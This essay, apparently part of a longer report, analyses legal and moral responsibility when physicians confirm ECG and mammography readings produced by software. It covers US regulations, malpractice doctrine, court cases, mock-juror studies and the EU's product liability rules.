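The US mammography rules are much stricter about who may read. The federal regulation (eCFR, *Quality standards*) requires a physician to have a licence, 60 hours of education in mammography, and either board certification or at least three months of formal training. The physician must also read 240 examinations under supervision before reading alone, and then at least 960 every two years, or about nine a week. By comparison, the CADET II readers each read more than 5,000 a year.

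Medicare has no equivalent standard for ECGs. When specialists objected that they were better qualified than emergency physicians, the agency replied that it had no legal basis for restricting ECG interpretation to board-certified cardiologists. It pointed out that Congress had set special qualifications for mammography.

Each mammography report must name the physician who interpreted the images and give an overall assessment in one of a fixed set of categories. It must also include a breast density assessment. FDA guidance accepts the use of cleared software for that assessment but adds that interpretation "must be performed by a physician" with the required qualifications. The regulation's requirements for physicians and reports do not set a minimum reading time or require the physician to read the images before seeing the CAD marks. The regulation entitles the people who run a facility's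 quality assurance programme to "adequate time" for those duties, but it has no similar provision for the physician reading the mammograms.

The rules also require evidence of each physician's results, which is a better indication of reading quality than a signature. Since September 2024, facilities have had to calculate every interpreting physician's recall rate, cancer detection rate and positive predictive value. None of these measures directly counts missed cancers, although facilities must also review any breast cancers they later learn of among their patients. Inspectors generally check that a facility has done the calculations, but the FDA does not expect them to record the numbers. If the physician uses CAD or AI, the results will also reflect the software's contribution.

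### What the makers' instructions ask for

Intended-use statements for ECG software assume that a physician is involved but are vague about what the physician does. An earlier statement for GE's 12SL program, which FDA cleared in 2006, reads that the interpretation "is then confirmed, edited, or deleted by the physician". The 2015 version, reproduced in Innolitics' *12SL ECG Analysis Program*, replaces "is then" with "may then be". Taken literally, the new wording makes review optional. The change may only reflect drafting, because GE HealthCare (2022) still tells users that a physician must always review the ECG "in the context of the patient".

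An overreader who sees only a tracing, an age and a sex can't easily follow that instruction. The same difficulty arises with AccurECG, a program for portable ECG recordings, which the FDA cleared in December 2025 as an aid for physicians to combine with the patient's background, history and symptoms (FDA, 2025). AliveCor's *Instructions for Use for Kardia 12L System* requires the reviewing physician to be "capable of independently interpreting the ECG signal". This is a standard of ability, so a physician who could have read the tracing independently but instead agreed with the printout would meet it.

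CAD is different because its intended use specifies that the radiologist reads the mammogram before reviewing the marks. FDA set this condition for the ImageChecker in 1998 and was still using it 15 years later. In the approval reproduced in Innolitics' *Parascript AccuDetect 6.1.0*, the radiologist reviews the suspicious areas "after completing an initial read". An intended-use statement mainly limits what the manufacturer may market the product for. It doesn't require anyone to monitor the initial read, which could last only two seconds.

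| Rule or intended use | Must a physician look? | Must the physician read before seeing the output? | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare payment for an emergency ECG or X-ray interpretation | Yes | No | None |
| US mammography quality rules | Yes | No | None |
| 12SL ECG software (2015) | The physician "may" confirm, edit or delete | No, the software reads first | None |
| ImageChecker and AccuDetect CAD | Yes | Yes | None |

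Professional bodies have put more weight on responsibility than on method. Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) wrote *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* for five radiology societies in North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand. They repeat the societies' earlier position that ultimate responsibility for AI stays with "its human designers and operators", a group that includes more people than the radiologist who signs. They treat reading order as a factor in how developers should measure a tool's performance. They also warn that automation bias may get worse when radiologists are tired or too few to supervise the software, which is when a hospital is most likely to rely on it.

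In a 2005 NewYork-Presbyterian announcement, Paul Kligfield, who led the US heart societies' 2007 joint statement on ECGs, called physician overreading of ECGs "mandatory" because the software's rhythm statements were often wrong. Signing the report without examining the ECG carefully wouldn't address that problem.

### Signing after the fact

Physicians often sign quickly, for many patients, and late. A few physicians did the reading at Cedars-Sinai, as in NewYork-Presbyterian's study, where one of two cardiologists checked each of the 4,297 consecutive recordings. Concentrating the work probably makes the readers better at it, but it also leaves them with long queues. At the 45 seconds per tracing that Hillson and colleagues measured when the printout was available, a physician would need 90 minutes to read 120 ECGs. A physician with half an hour could spend 15 seconds on each.

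Hospitals also do readings in batches. Commenters on Medicare's payment rule described radiologists reading the night's emergency X-rays the next morning, and one community hospital called a radiologist in immediately only for the most serious cases. Those comments are about 30 years old and concern X-rays, but the 24-hour limit for overreading in Utrecht suggests that ECG readings can also come late, possibly after treatment has begun.

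A cardiologist who corrects a false atrial fibrillation report a day later can still spare the patient years of anticoagulants, but noticing a blocked artery that late will probably not save much heart muscle. The signature means the same thing in law and payment on both reports, though the physician had much more influence over the first patient's outcome.

### Can a physician answer for what nobody let them check?

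A physician who signs a wrong report under these conditions has a reasonable complaint. It can be set out as an argument:

1. People are responsible for an error only if they knew about it or could reasonably have known.
2. They must also have been able to prevent the error or limit its effects.
3. An overreader who has a long queue, no contact with the patient and a tracing that is already a day old often fails one or both conditions.
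4. So the overreader is often not truly responsible for a wrong report, even after signing it.

This evidence bears on premise 3. Overreading cardiologists corrected 72% of false atrial fibrillation readings, compared with the 94% that cardiologists corrected for their own patients. A cardiologist could therefore see most of these errors from the tracing alone, and an overreader who missed one could usually have known that the reading was wrong. The argument is much stronger for the tracing in the Swedish study whose P waves were small and clear in only one or two leads.

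Responsibility also depends on whether the physician could have checked. A cardiologist who had time to look but signed without looking was ignorant only by choice, so premise 1 does not excuse the signature. A cardiologist who had 15 seconds has a better excuse, unless they agreed to the queue knowing how it would affect the readings. Responsibility then depends on who set the workload, and a hospital manager will usually have had more say in that than the physician.

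The main reply to the argument is that people can accept responsibility in advance, as part of a role. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, cites a clear example, though she regards it with suspicion. Under US aviation rules, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft, whether or not the autopilot is flying. The pilot took on this responsibility by taking the job, so no one has to prove that the pilot had control when something went wrong.

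Having a physician sign the report helps the patient. Software can't explain itself to a patient or lose its licence, and without a named physician the manufacturer, hospital and ordering doctor might each point to the others. A physician who expects to answer for a report also has a reason to read it carefully. And a person can fairly be asked to explain an error and help put it right without being to blame for it, as a head of department answers for a colleague's mistake. I think the best defence of the signature is that the overreader can be answerable for every report they sign but to blame for only some of them, which means treating responsibility and fault as separate.

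But the same aviation rule makes the pilot the "final authority" over the flight, so a pilot can refuse to take off. An overreading cardiologist can change the words of a report, but often can't shorten the queue, choose the software or make treatment wait. Accepting responsibility in advance is fair only if the person could refuse or at least change the conditions. Accepting responsibility also doesn't prevent the error. If the signature means only "I accept the consequences", a patient who bleeds because of the anticoagulant has someone to complain to, but was no less likely to be given the drug.

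### The nearest human

This kind of responsibility can create what the anthropologist Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technological system.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the automation handed control to the pilots, and they failed to recover from a stall. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but this aircraft still had the old ones. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion. Elish argues that certification made this focus on the pilots almost inevitable. Regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if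 it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so a failed handover can only count as the pilot's failure.

The FDA's treatment of ECG software has a similar gap. The agency cleared the 2015 version of 12SL after technical testing, without a clinical study, and did not require evidence of how often physicians catch the program's mistakes. When a physician misses one, the program has still performed as its clearance describes, and the failure is in the physician's review.

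Elish also describes a 2015 Tesla proposal for drivers to "sign off" on each automated lane change by pressing the turn signal. The click would make the car's decision the driver's own. Similarly, a physician's signature on an unedited ECG report can make the computer's interpretation the physician's own.

Elish herself supplies some of the good objections to applying her idea of the moral crumple zone to medicine. She does not claim that every automated system has one. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Investigators traced the fault to software, and the press blamed the computer rather than the technicians. Apart from patients' reports of pain, the technicians had no way to detect the malfunction, and inquiries had been under way for months before the public heard about the accidents. Elish writes about how the public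 assigns blame and leaves legal liability aside. She accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, since machines can't be accountable in the same way, and that automation has made flying much safer.

A misread ECG usually comes to light slowly and without publicity. The physician had evidence of the error in the tracing. The tracing stays in the record, and an expert who already knows the correct reading can point to the missed P waves. Mammography facilities must keep images that they can display without CAD marks, so a reviewer can later see a cancer that the radiologist missed. They don't have to keep the marked version, so the radiologist's error could be easier to reconstruct than the software's part in it.

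The term "crumple zone" implies misplaced blame, so it doesn't fit a physician who should have caught the error. But whether the physician should have caught it depends on how often competent physicians catch that error under the same conditions. If a hospital's overreaders catch 95 of every 100 false readings of a certain type, a miss suggests carelessness. If they catch 30, the hospital is mostly blaming the individual for the normal result of how it set up overreading. Few hospitals have measured their correction rates, so almost none know which case applies to them.

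A hospital could let physicians state how they reviewed each ECG. The signing screen could offer "read before seeing the computer statement", "compared with the computer statement, no disagreement" and "not reviewed", and record how long the physician had the tracing open. That record would be better evidence that the physician looked than the physician's word. Physicians might avoid the weaker options if they thought a lawyer would read them, and a hospital that wanted honest answers would have to accept some reports marked "not reviewed". A doctor later considering an anticoagulant for one of those patients would then know to check the tracing.

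## Who is legally responsible for a confirmed error

In a hypothetical case, a 74-year-old woman has an ECG at a routine clinic visit. Extra beats make her normal rhythm look irregular, and the software prints "atrial fibrillation". Her physician accepts this without checking the tracing and prescribes an anticoagulant. The next day, a hospital cardiologist confirms the report unchanged, also without checking the tracing. Three months later, she has a serious stomach bleed.

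In the United States, the patient could sue the physician, the cardiologist, the hospital and the company that made the software. The physicians are the easiest to sue successfully and the company is the hardest, although the error started in its software.

### The two physicians

To win a malpractice suit, a patient has to show that a physician owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them damage. Each of these has to be more likely than not to be true.

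The physician who ordered the ECG plainly owed the patient a duty of care. The cardiologist who interpreted it never met her, but US courts generally accept that a physician who interprets a test for a patient's care owes that patient a competent reading. LSU Law Center's legal guide *Cardiology* (1993) goes further. It says that cardiologists who review routine ECGs must make sure someone acts properly on the results, and that they should know whether the patient's drugs suit the findings, which an overreader can't tell from the tracing alone.

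The hospital might argue that the late reading was quality control rather than care, which is how Medicare sometimes treats it. That argument is weak if the confirmed report is in the patient's chart for other physicians to use.

Breach depends on the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent physician in the same specialty would have done. The patient would need another physician to read the tracing in court and testify that a competent colleague would have seen the P waves. Research on correction rates would help her more against the cardiologist than against her primary care physician, because cardiologists usually catch this error. Overreading cardiologists caught 72% of false atrial fibrillation readings, compared with 53% for Swedish primary care physicians.

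Those averages can't decide the case, since the jury has to judge this tracing and some tracings are misread by nearly everyone. It is also no defence that many physicians make the same mistake. Courts protect physicians who follow the practice of a "respectable minority" of the profession, but that rule is for deliberate choices between treatments. The patient's better argument against the primary care physician may be that anyone unsure of the rhythm should have asked a cardiologist before starting a drug that can cause bleeding. In the Swedish study, asking a cardiologist corrected the diagnosis every time.

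A claim can fail for lack of causation even when the carelessness is obvious. If the cardiologist signed without looking at the tracing, that is a breach. But if the P waves were so faint that a careful cardiologist would probably have missed them too, the breach did not cause the bleed. Timing also matters. The cardiologist had three months in which a correction could have stopped the drug. If the patient had bled on the first evening, only the ordering physician's mistake could have caused it.

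She also has to show that the drug caused the bleed, since older people sometimes bleed without the drug. Suppose people on anticoagulants have 3.5 major bleeds per 100 patients a year, which is within the Swedish researchers' range, and similar people who don't take the drug have 1.5 (an invented figure). Then the drug accounts for 2 of every 3.5 bleeds, or 57%, and she just passes the test. If the untreated rate is 2, the drug accounts for 43%, and the statistics alone would not be enough. Roughly, the drug has to more than double the risk. Otherwise her experts need something in her own history, such as the absence of any ulcer, to show that the drug probably caused her bleed.

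She has damage to claim for, unlike most patients in her position. No Swedish patient given anticoagulants because of a false reading had a major bleed. Someone who took an unnecessary drug for a year and had an unnecessary ultrasound has lost little that a court would compensate. American lawyers in these cases usually work for a share of the award, so few would take such a claim. Lawsuits therefore follow only a small fraction of the errors physicians confirm.

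If both physicians were negligent, the jury can divide the fault between them. The cardiologist will argue that the ordering physician saw the patient in person and prescribed the drug before the confirmation arrived. The ordering physician will argue that a specialist's confirmation was a good reason to keep her on it.

### The hospital

An employer is liable for its employees' negligence at work. If the hospital employs the cardiologist, the patient can sue the hospital without showing that its managers did anything wrong. Many American hospital physicians are independent contractors, but the hospital may still be liable if it presented the cardiologist as its own and the patient reasonably relied on that. This is easier to show for an emergency physician she met than for an overreader she didn't know about until the lawsuit.

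Hospitals also have their own duties, such as checking that physicians are competent before letting them practise there. With overreading, a hospital is more likely to fail in passing on corrections. *Cardiac Event Mismanaged in ER*, a case discussion from the malpractice insurer CRICO, deals with overreads that come back after the patient has gone home and nobody calls the patient. If the cardiologist in the invented case had corrected the report and the correction had sat unread in a computer, the hospital would be the natural defendant.

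It is less clear whether a hospital is liable for its choice of software. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, the New Mexico Court of Appeals refused to hold a hospital liable without fault for badly designed jaw implants that the treating physician had selected. The court left open whether a hospital could be negligent for failing to investigate an implant, and worried about making every hospital repeat the FDA's work with less data. With ECG software, the patient's case is stronger in one respect, because the hospital selects the software and physicians have to use it.

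The hospital also decides how long the overreading queue is. If it had measured how often its overreaders correct the computer, found that they very rarely do, and changed nothing, that would be strong evidence against it. This gives hospitals a reason not to measure. Many states keep internal quality reviews out of court, which should weaken that reason, but the protection varies.

### Why the manufacturer is hard to reach

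Under strict product liability, an injured person can sue a manufacturer for a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. The defect can be in the product's design, in how the particular item was made, or in its warnings. Courts have hesitated to apply this rule to medical software. Some have treated the software as a service that advises the professional who makes the decision, and strict liability doesn't cover services. That reasoning fits a program on a hospital server better than one built into an ECG cart, which is a physical machine.

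The learned-intermediary doctrine can make a claim about inadequate warnings harder to win. Under it, makers of prescription drugs and many medical devices owe their warnings to the physician, who is expected to understand them and decide for the patient. GE HealthCare could argue that its manual met this duty by warning about physician review. The patient might answer that the warning is too general because it omits how often the program mistakes extra beats for fibrillation. But she would still have to show that a better warning would have changed her physician's decision, which is difficult if the physician never opened the manual.

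The doctrine doesn't protect the company from a claim that the program was badly designed. To win that claim, she would usually need to show that a safer design was feasible. A newer program that read her tracing correctly would be useful evidence but not conclusive, since a program that is better on average can be worse on some tracings. The company would also argue that the physician's review was the real safeguard, so the physician's failure was the real cause of the harm. She could reply that the failure was foreseeable, because researchers have been publishing evidence for decades that physicians accept wrong printouts.

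Legal responsibility is harder to prove when nobody can explain the software's answer. Sullivan and Schweikart (2019), in *Are Current Tort Liability Doctrines Adequate for Addressing Injury Caused by AI?*, single out recommendations that neither physicians nor makers can explain. The review *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* makes a similar point about proving causation. Errors should be easier to trace in older ECG programs that use fixed rules, because an expert with the code could find the rule that caused the error. But the code is secret, so the patient would need a court order to get it.

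Federal law adds another obstacle for some devices. Congress barred states from imposing safety requirements on a medical device that differ from or add to the FDA's, and a state court's award of damages can count as such a requirement. The scope of this rule, called preemption, depends on how the device got to market.

The Supreme Court has treated patients' claims against device makers differently depending on how the FDA reviewed the device. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court let claims over a failed pacemaker proceed because the FDA had cleared it through the 510(k) process. In that process, the FDA reviews whether a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, rather than whether it is safe. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court held that federal law barred claims over a catheter that had ruptured in a patient's coronary artery. The catheter had gone through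 premarket approval, which requires the maker to give the FDA scientific evidence of safety and effectiveness.

| Device | Route through the FDA | Does federal law bar a patient's claim? |
|---|---|---|
| ImageChecker (1998) and AccuDetect, mammography CAD | Premarket approval | Probably, for claims about design or warnings |
| New mammography CAD of the same type since 2020 | Clearance as equivalent | Mostly not |
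| 12SL, ECG software | Clearance as equivalent | Mostly not |
| IDx-DR, autonomous eye diagnosis | De Novo, for new types of lower-risk device | Unsettled |

The early CAD systems have the strongest protection from lawsuits. A woman who argued from the British experiments that the ImageChecker's label should have warned radiologists about unmarked cancers would be asking a state court to add to the label the FDA had approved. She could still sue if the maker had broken the FDA's requirements, but an unmarked cancer is not evidence that it did.

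The woman with the false atrial fibrillation reading probably would not face this bar. Her difficulty is that the software's intended use calls for a physician to review its reading before anyone acts on it.

### What has reached the courts

Published decisions about CAD marks or computer-read ECGs are rare. The clearest is *Gray v. Fairview Gen. Hosp.* (Ohio Court of Appeals, 2004), in which the software helped the radiologist.

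Diane Gray had a screening mammogram in June 1998, the month the FDA approved the first CAD system, and the radiologist reported nothing suspicious. Physicians diagnosed her with breast cancer in March 2000. She sued, arguing that the 1998 films showed calcium deposits that the radiologist should have followed up, and she died before the appeal was decided.

Michael Ulissey, who co-wrote the Texas study that had found a large gain from CAD, was one of the defence's experts. He ran the 1998 films through a CAD system, which marked nothing. He told the jury that when the software leaves calcium unmarked, the chance that the film contains no malignant calcium is above 99%. The jury found that Gray had not proved negligence.

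On appeal, Gray's lawyers argued that the CAD result was hearsay, a statement made outside court by someone the other side can't cross-examine. The judges disagreed because the result was a device's calculation from the X-ray, not a person's statement. They did not decide whether CAD was reliable enough for a jury to hear about. Gray's lawyers had not objected to its reliability at trial, so the judges asked only whether admitting the evidence had been a gross error, and found that it had not. One of her two experts had noticed the calcium only after seeing the later films, and could not testify that the radiologist had fallen below the standard of care.

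Ridley's *CAD results as evidence in Ohio trial may open door* summarizes an article by the radiologists Brenner and colleagues. They took the case to show that an appeal court had accepted CAD results as reliable supporting evidence, which is more than the judges decided.

Ulissey's 99% is also weaker evidence than it must have sounded. Only about five screened women in 1,000 have cancer, so the same statement is true of almost any screening film before anyone runs the software. The jury, however, was considering a breast in which cancer appeared within two years. Malpractice suits come from cancers that radiologists missed, and in the British trial the software tended to miss those too. The software did have one advantage over the human experts, since knowledge of the later cancer could not influence it. The defence got the same advantage from another expert, James Simpson, who read Gray's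 mammograms in chronological order.

The opposite problem arises when a radiologist dismisses a mark. A study in the journal Radiology, reported in Diagnostic Imaging's *Ignoring breast CAD findings need not breach standard of care*, argued that taking no action on a mark does not breach the standard of care if an experienced radiologist judged the tissue normal or benign. Any other rule would be unworkable because radiologists have to dismiss so many false marks. Concern about liability has still affected record-keeping. Radiologists at a 2005 conference in Berlin debated whether practices should save the marks. Matthew Freedman, a radiologist and expert witness, said there that no suit over a missed breast cancer had been won or lost on CAD records. AuntMinnie pointed to *Gray* as a possible exception.

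For ECGs, the available accounts mostly describe settlements and lawyers' experience. emDocs' *Medical Malpractice Insights* describes an emergency physician who overrode a correct computer reading and called the ECG normal. He insisted that he always disregarded the computer because he had more experience. The patient's internist blamed the cardiologist, who replied that the ECG had been normal when he saw the patient. The case settled before trial for $6 million.

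Kusterbeck, a medical journalist, quotes Ryan Shuirman, a North Carolina defence lawyer who has recently seen many claims that centre on the computer's findings. In his typical example, a patient has chest pain and the software prints "bundle branch block", a delay in the heart's electrical wiring. The block may be unrelated to the pain, but a later physician needs to know about it. If the emergency physician ignores the statement without writing down why, it remains in the record.

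A 2018 New Jersey appeal, described by the law firm Holland & Knight (2018), helps explain why courts seldom discuss the software. A woman had died after taking weight-loss drugs that a computer program recommended. The trial judge ruled for the defendants without a trial, but the appeal judges reversed the ruling. They held that the family's medical expert did not need to know anything about the program, because the question was whether the drugs were right for the patient. Courts would probably treat a suit over a false atrial fibrillation reading the same way. The patient would need a cardiologist to explain the tracing, but who or what first misread it would make little difference to her case.

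Many more claims settle than reach a jury, and few personal-injury claims end in a written opinion, according to a review of software injuries reposted on the blog Ethical Psychology. The scarcity of court decisions is therefore weak evidence of how often such errors injure patients.

### Following the advice or rejecting it

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) had few cases to draw on, so *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* reasons from ordinary malpractice law. It considers software that recommends a treatment. The treatment may be standard or unusual, the recommendation may be right or wrong for the patient, and the physician may follow or reject it, which gives eight combinations.

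| Software recommends | Is it right for this patient? | Physician | Injury? | Physician liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Yes | Follows | No | No |
| Standard care | Yes | Rejects | Yes | Yes |
| Standard care | No | Follows | Yes | No |
| Standard care | No | Rejects | No | No |
| Nonstandard care | Yes | Follows | No | No |
| Nonstandard care | Yes | Rejects | Yes | No |
| Nonstandard care | No | Follows | Yes | Yes |
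| Nonstandard care | No | Rejects | No | No |

In the table, the physician is liable only in the two rows where nonstandard care injured the patient, whatever the software recommended. A physician who wants to avoid lawsuits should therefore use the software only to confirm standard treatment, even when its unusual advice is better. These results could change with the standard of care. If competent physicians come to rely on such software, following an unusual recommendation may become defensible, and rejecting a correct one may eventually become negligent.

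ECG readings don't fit this scheme well. Anticoagulants are standard care for many patients with atrial fibrillation, which would put the bleeding woman in the third row, with no liability. But she didn't have atrial fibrillation, and giving an anticoagulant to someone with a normal rhythm is not standard care, which would put her in the seventh row. The answer depends on whether a competent physician would have recognized the rhythm, which the table doesn't account for.

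### What mock jurors decide

Jurors may judge liability differently from law professors, so Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested the four cases in which the patient is injured. They gave each member of a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults one version of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. The software recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or 4,500 mg. The physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed her. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision, with higher ratings meaning less blame.

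Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They added German adults and German physicians because German courts rely heavily on judge-appointed medical experts.

| Advice and decision (patient harmed each time) | Price and colleagues' prediction | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
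|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | Not liable | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard, rejected | Liable | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard, accepted | Liable | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard, rejected | Not liable | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

The rows on nonstandard advice contradict the prediction. In 2020, Americans judged a physician who followed a computer's advice to give five times the normal dose somewhat more reasonable than one who rejected the advice and gave the normal dose. Participants in the newer samples judged the two about equally reasonable. Every group judged the physician who accepted standard advice more reasonable than the one who rejected it.

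The patient was always harmed in the study, so any physician who rejected the advice had rejected advice that turned out to be right. Participants may have blamed the physician for ignoring a correct answer rather than for disagreeing with software. They also heard no expert witnesses and did not deliberate. A third of those who finished the 2020 survey failed the comprehension checks, although including them did not change the result. In the United States, the gap between the best and worst ratings shrank from 1.9 points to 0.7, so attitudes may be changing, or the original effect may have been partly due to chance.

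An experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, published in 2025, is closer to the work of an overreader, since the radiologist in it misses something. Garris (2025), in *Fault Lines*, reports that more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits, one over a brain bleed and one over an abnormality in the chest. The researchers assigned them at random to versions with no AI, with AI that also missed the abnormality, or with AI that found it. Some people also learned the AI's error rates. These are the results for the brain bleed:

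| What jurors heard about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI in the story | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in all five versions. The rise to nearly 75% when the software had been right is too large to be chance. The fall from 56% to 50% could easily be chance, because splitting about 1,300 people among five versions leaves roughly 260 in each at most. A physician's position is therefore much worse when the software was right, but may not be helped much by the mere fact that the software was also wrong.

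Jurors judged the radiologist less harshly when they were told the AI's error rates. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that this also happened when the radiologist had disagreed with the AI. Bernstein thinks that people assume AI gets everything right until someone corrects them, which explains the jurors' leniency toward a radiologist who overruled it. When both missed the bleed, it seems more likely that jurors who learned that the software rarely misses one could infer that this bleed was hard to see.

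Whether the radiologist reads a scan before seeing the AI's result also matters to jurors. A study that Penn State announced in March 2026 used a case in which the software correctly flagged a brain bleed, the radiologist disagreed, and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered permanent brain damage. According to the study's preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people heard one of two versions. The radiologist either read the scan once with the AI's result in view, or read it first without the AI and then again with it. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% found fault after a single reading and 53% after two.

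The jurors favored physicians who read the test before seeing the software's answer, although the patient's injury was identical, so they were rewarding the appearance of care. A hospital could get that protection with a hasty first reading. Reading first is also better supported on medical grounds, so the legal incentive is useful here. In ordinary ECG overreading, however, the physician reads once, with the software's answer in view.

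None of these experiments tested the bleeding woman's case, in which the physician agrees with a false alarm. Together with the settlement over the overruled ECG, though, they suggest that physicians face more legal risk when they overrule correct software than when they agree with incorrect software. This is a bad incentive because physicians catch the software's errors only when they disagree with it, and those worried about lawsuits will disagree less often, especially on doubtful tracings, where a second opinion is most useful.

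### Europe's new rules for software makers

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. European patients will therefore not have to argue that an ECG program is a product rather than a service. The directive also allows makers to be held liable for defects that their updates introduce.

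If a patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causal link that she has shown to be likely. A physician's contributing mistake does not reduce the company's liability to her, so the physician's signature protects the company much less than it would protect an American manufacturer.

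But the directive doesn't make companies pay for every wrong reading. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and they aren't entitled to expect ECG software to be right every time. If 7% of a program's atrial fibrillation readings are wrong, that may be acceptable when a physician is supposed to check them. Older ECG carts will also stay in use for years, and the 1985 rules will still apply to them unless a major update makes them count as new products.

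The European Commission proposed a companion law to make it easier to prove that someone's fault in using AI caused an injury, but withdrew it in 2025. Claims against physicians remain under national law. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology*, a Romanian paper, lists the usual requirements of harm, fault and a causal link between them, which are similar to the American ones.

### Makers that accept liability

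A company can also accept liability voluntarily. Digital Diagnostics makes IDx-DR, which checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist reading the images. The company carries malpractice insurance for the system and accepts liability for injuries that arise from it.

Accepting liability makes commercial sense for the maker of a system that diagnoses eye disease without a specialist, because a clinic with no eye doctor would be unlikely to buy it if the clinic had to answer for the diagnosis. The system also answers one narrow question, so an insurer can estimate the cost of its errors. An ECG program prints dozens of different statements about patients ranging from athletes to people in intensive care, and its maker can point to a physician's signature. Hospitals could still ask ECG companies to reimburse them for losses the software causes. This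 wouldn't change whom the patient could sue, but a company's refusal would give the hospital some indication of how much the company trusts its own program.

### Where the liability should fall

In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of radiologists expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for a bad outcome from AI, and another 41% favoured sharing the responsibility with the manufacturer.

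The arguments for leaving legal responsibility with the physician are mostly practical. A patient can find the physician's name on the report, the physician has insurance, and the court needs only an expert who can read an ECG. The threat of a lawsuit may also encourage care, but it can't reduce the number of tests waiting to be read, and it gives physicians a reason to agree with the software.

The software's maker can correct an error in every hospital at once, and if it were liable, the price of the software would include the cost of its mistakes. But the company might protect itself by changing what the software reports. If it had to pay for missed cancers, its cheapest defence would be to mark more spots, and false marks were already the main problem with CAD. ECG software would probably print more warnings such as "possible infarct", which physicians would learn to ignore.

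Physicians and software makers can both prevent harm. In the Swedish figures, the software was wrong for 89 patients, and if physicians accepted 47% of those readings, 42 patients would leave with a false diagnosis. Halving the software's errors would reduce that to 21. If physicians instead caught 72% of the errors, as the American overreaders did, the number would fall to 25, and with both improvements it would be about 12. This assumes that the remaining errors would be no harder to catch. A rule that puts the whole cost on one side gives the other no financial reason to improve.

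In *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, Price and Cohen (2024) propose making hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries within their systems. They note that medical AI can perform very differently from place to place, and that a hospital is well placed to see how it performs on its own patients. This seems the best of the proposals for confirmed ECG errors, because the hospital chooses the software, sets the queue, decides whether the overreader sees the printout first and can measure the correction rate, and because a patient would not have to work out which of two physicians missed the P waves.

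Greater hospital liability can also harm patients. *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021) notes that liability affects which tools hospitals adopt. If a hospital went from paying for a third of injuries to paying for two thirds, it would save money only if the software cut injuries by more than half, so it might turn down a program that prevented 40% of them. Contracts that make the manufacturer pay part of the cost would reduce this problem. Price and Cohen add the condition that hospitals must have access to the information they need. ECG buyers currently can't find out which rule the program uses for atrial fibrillation.
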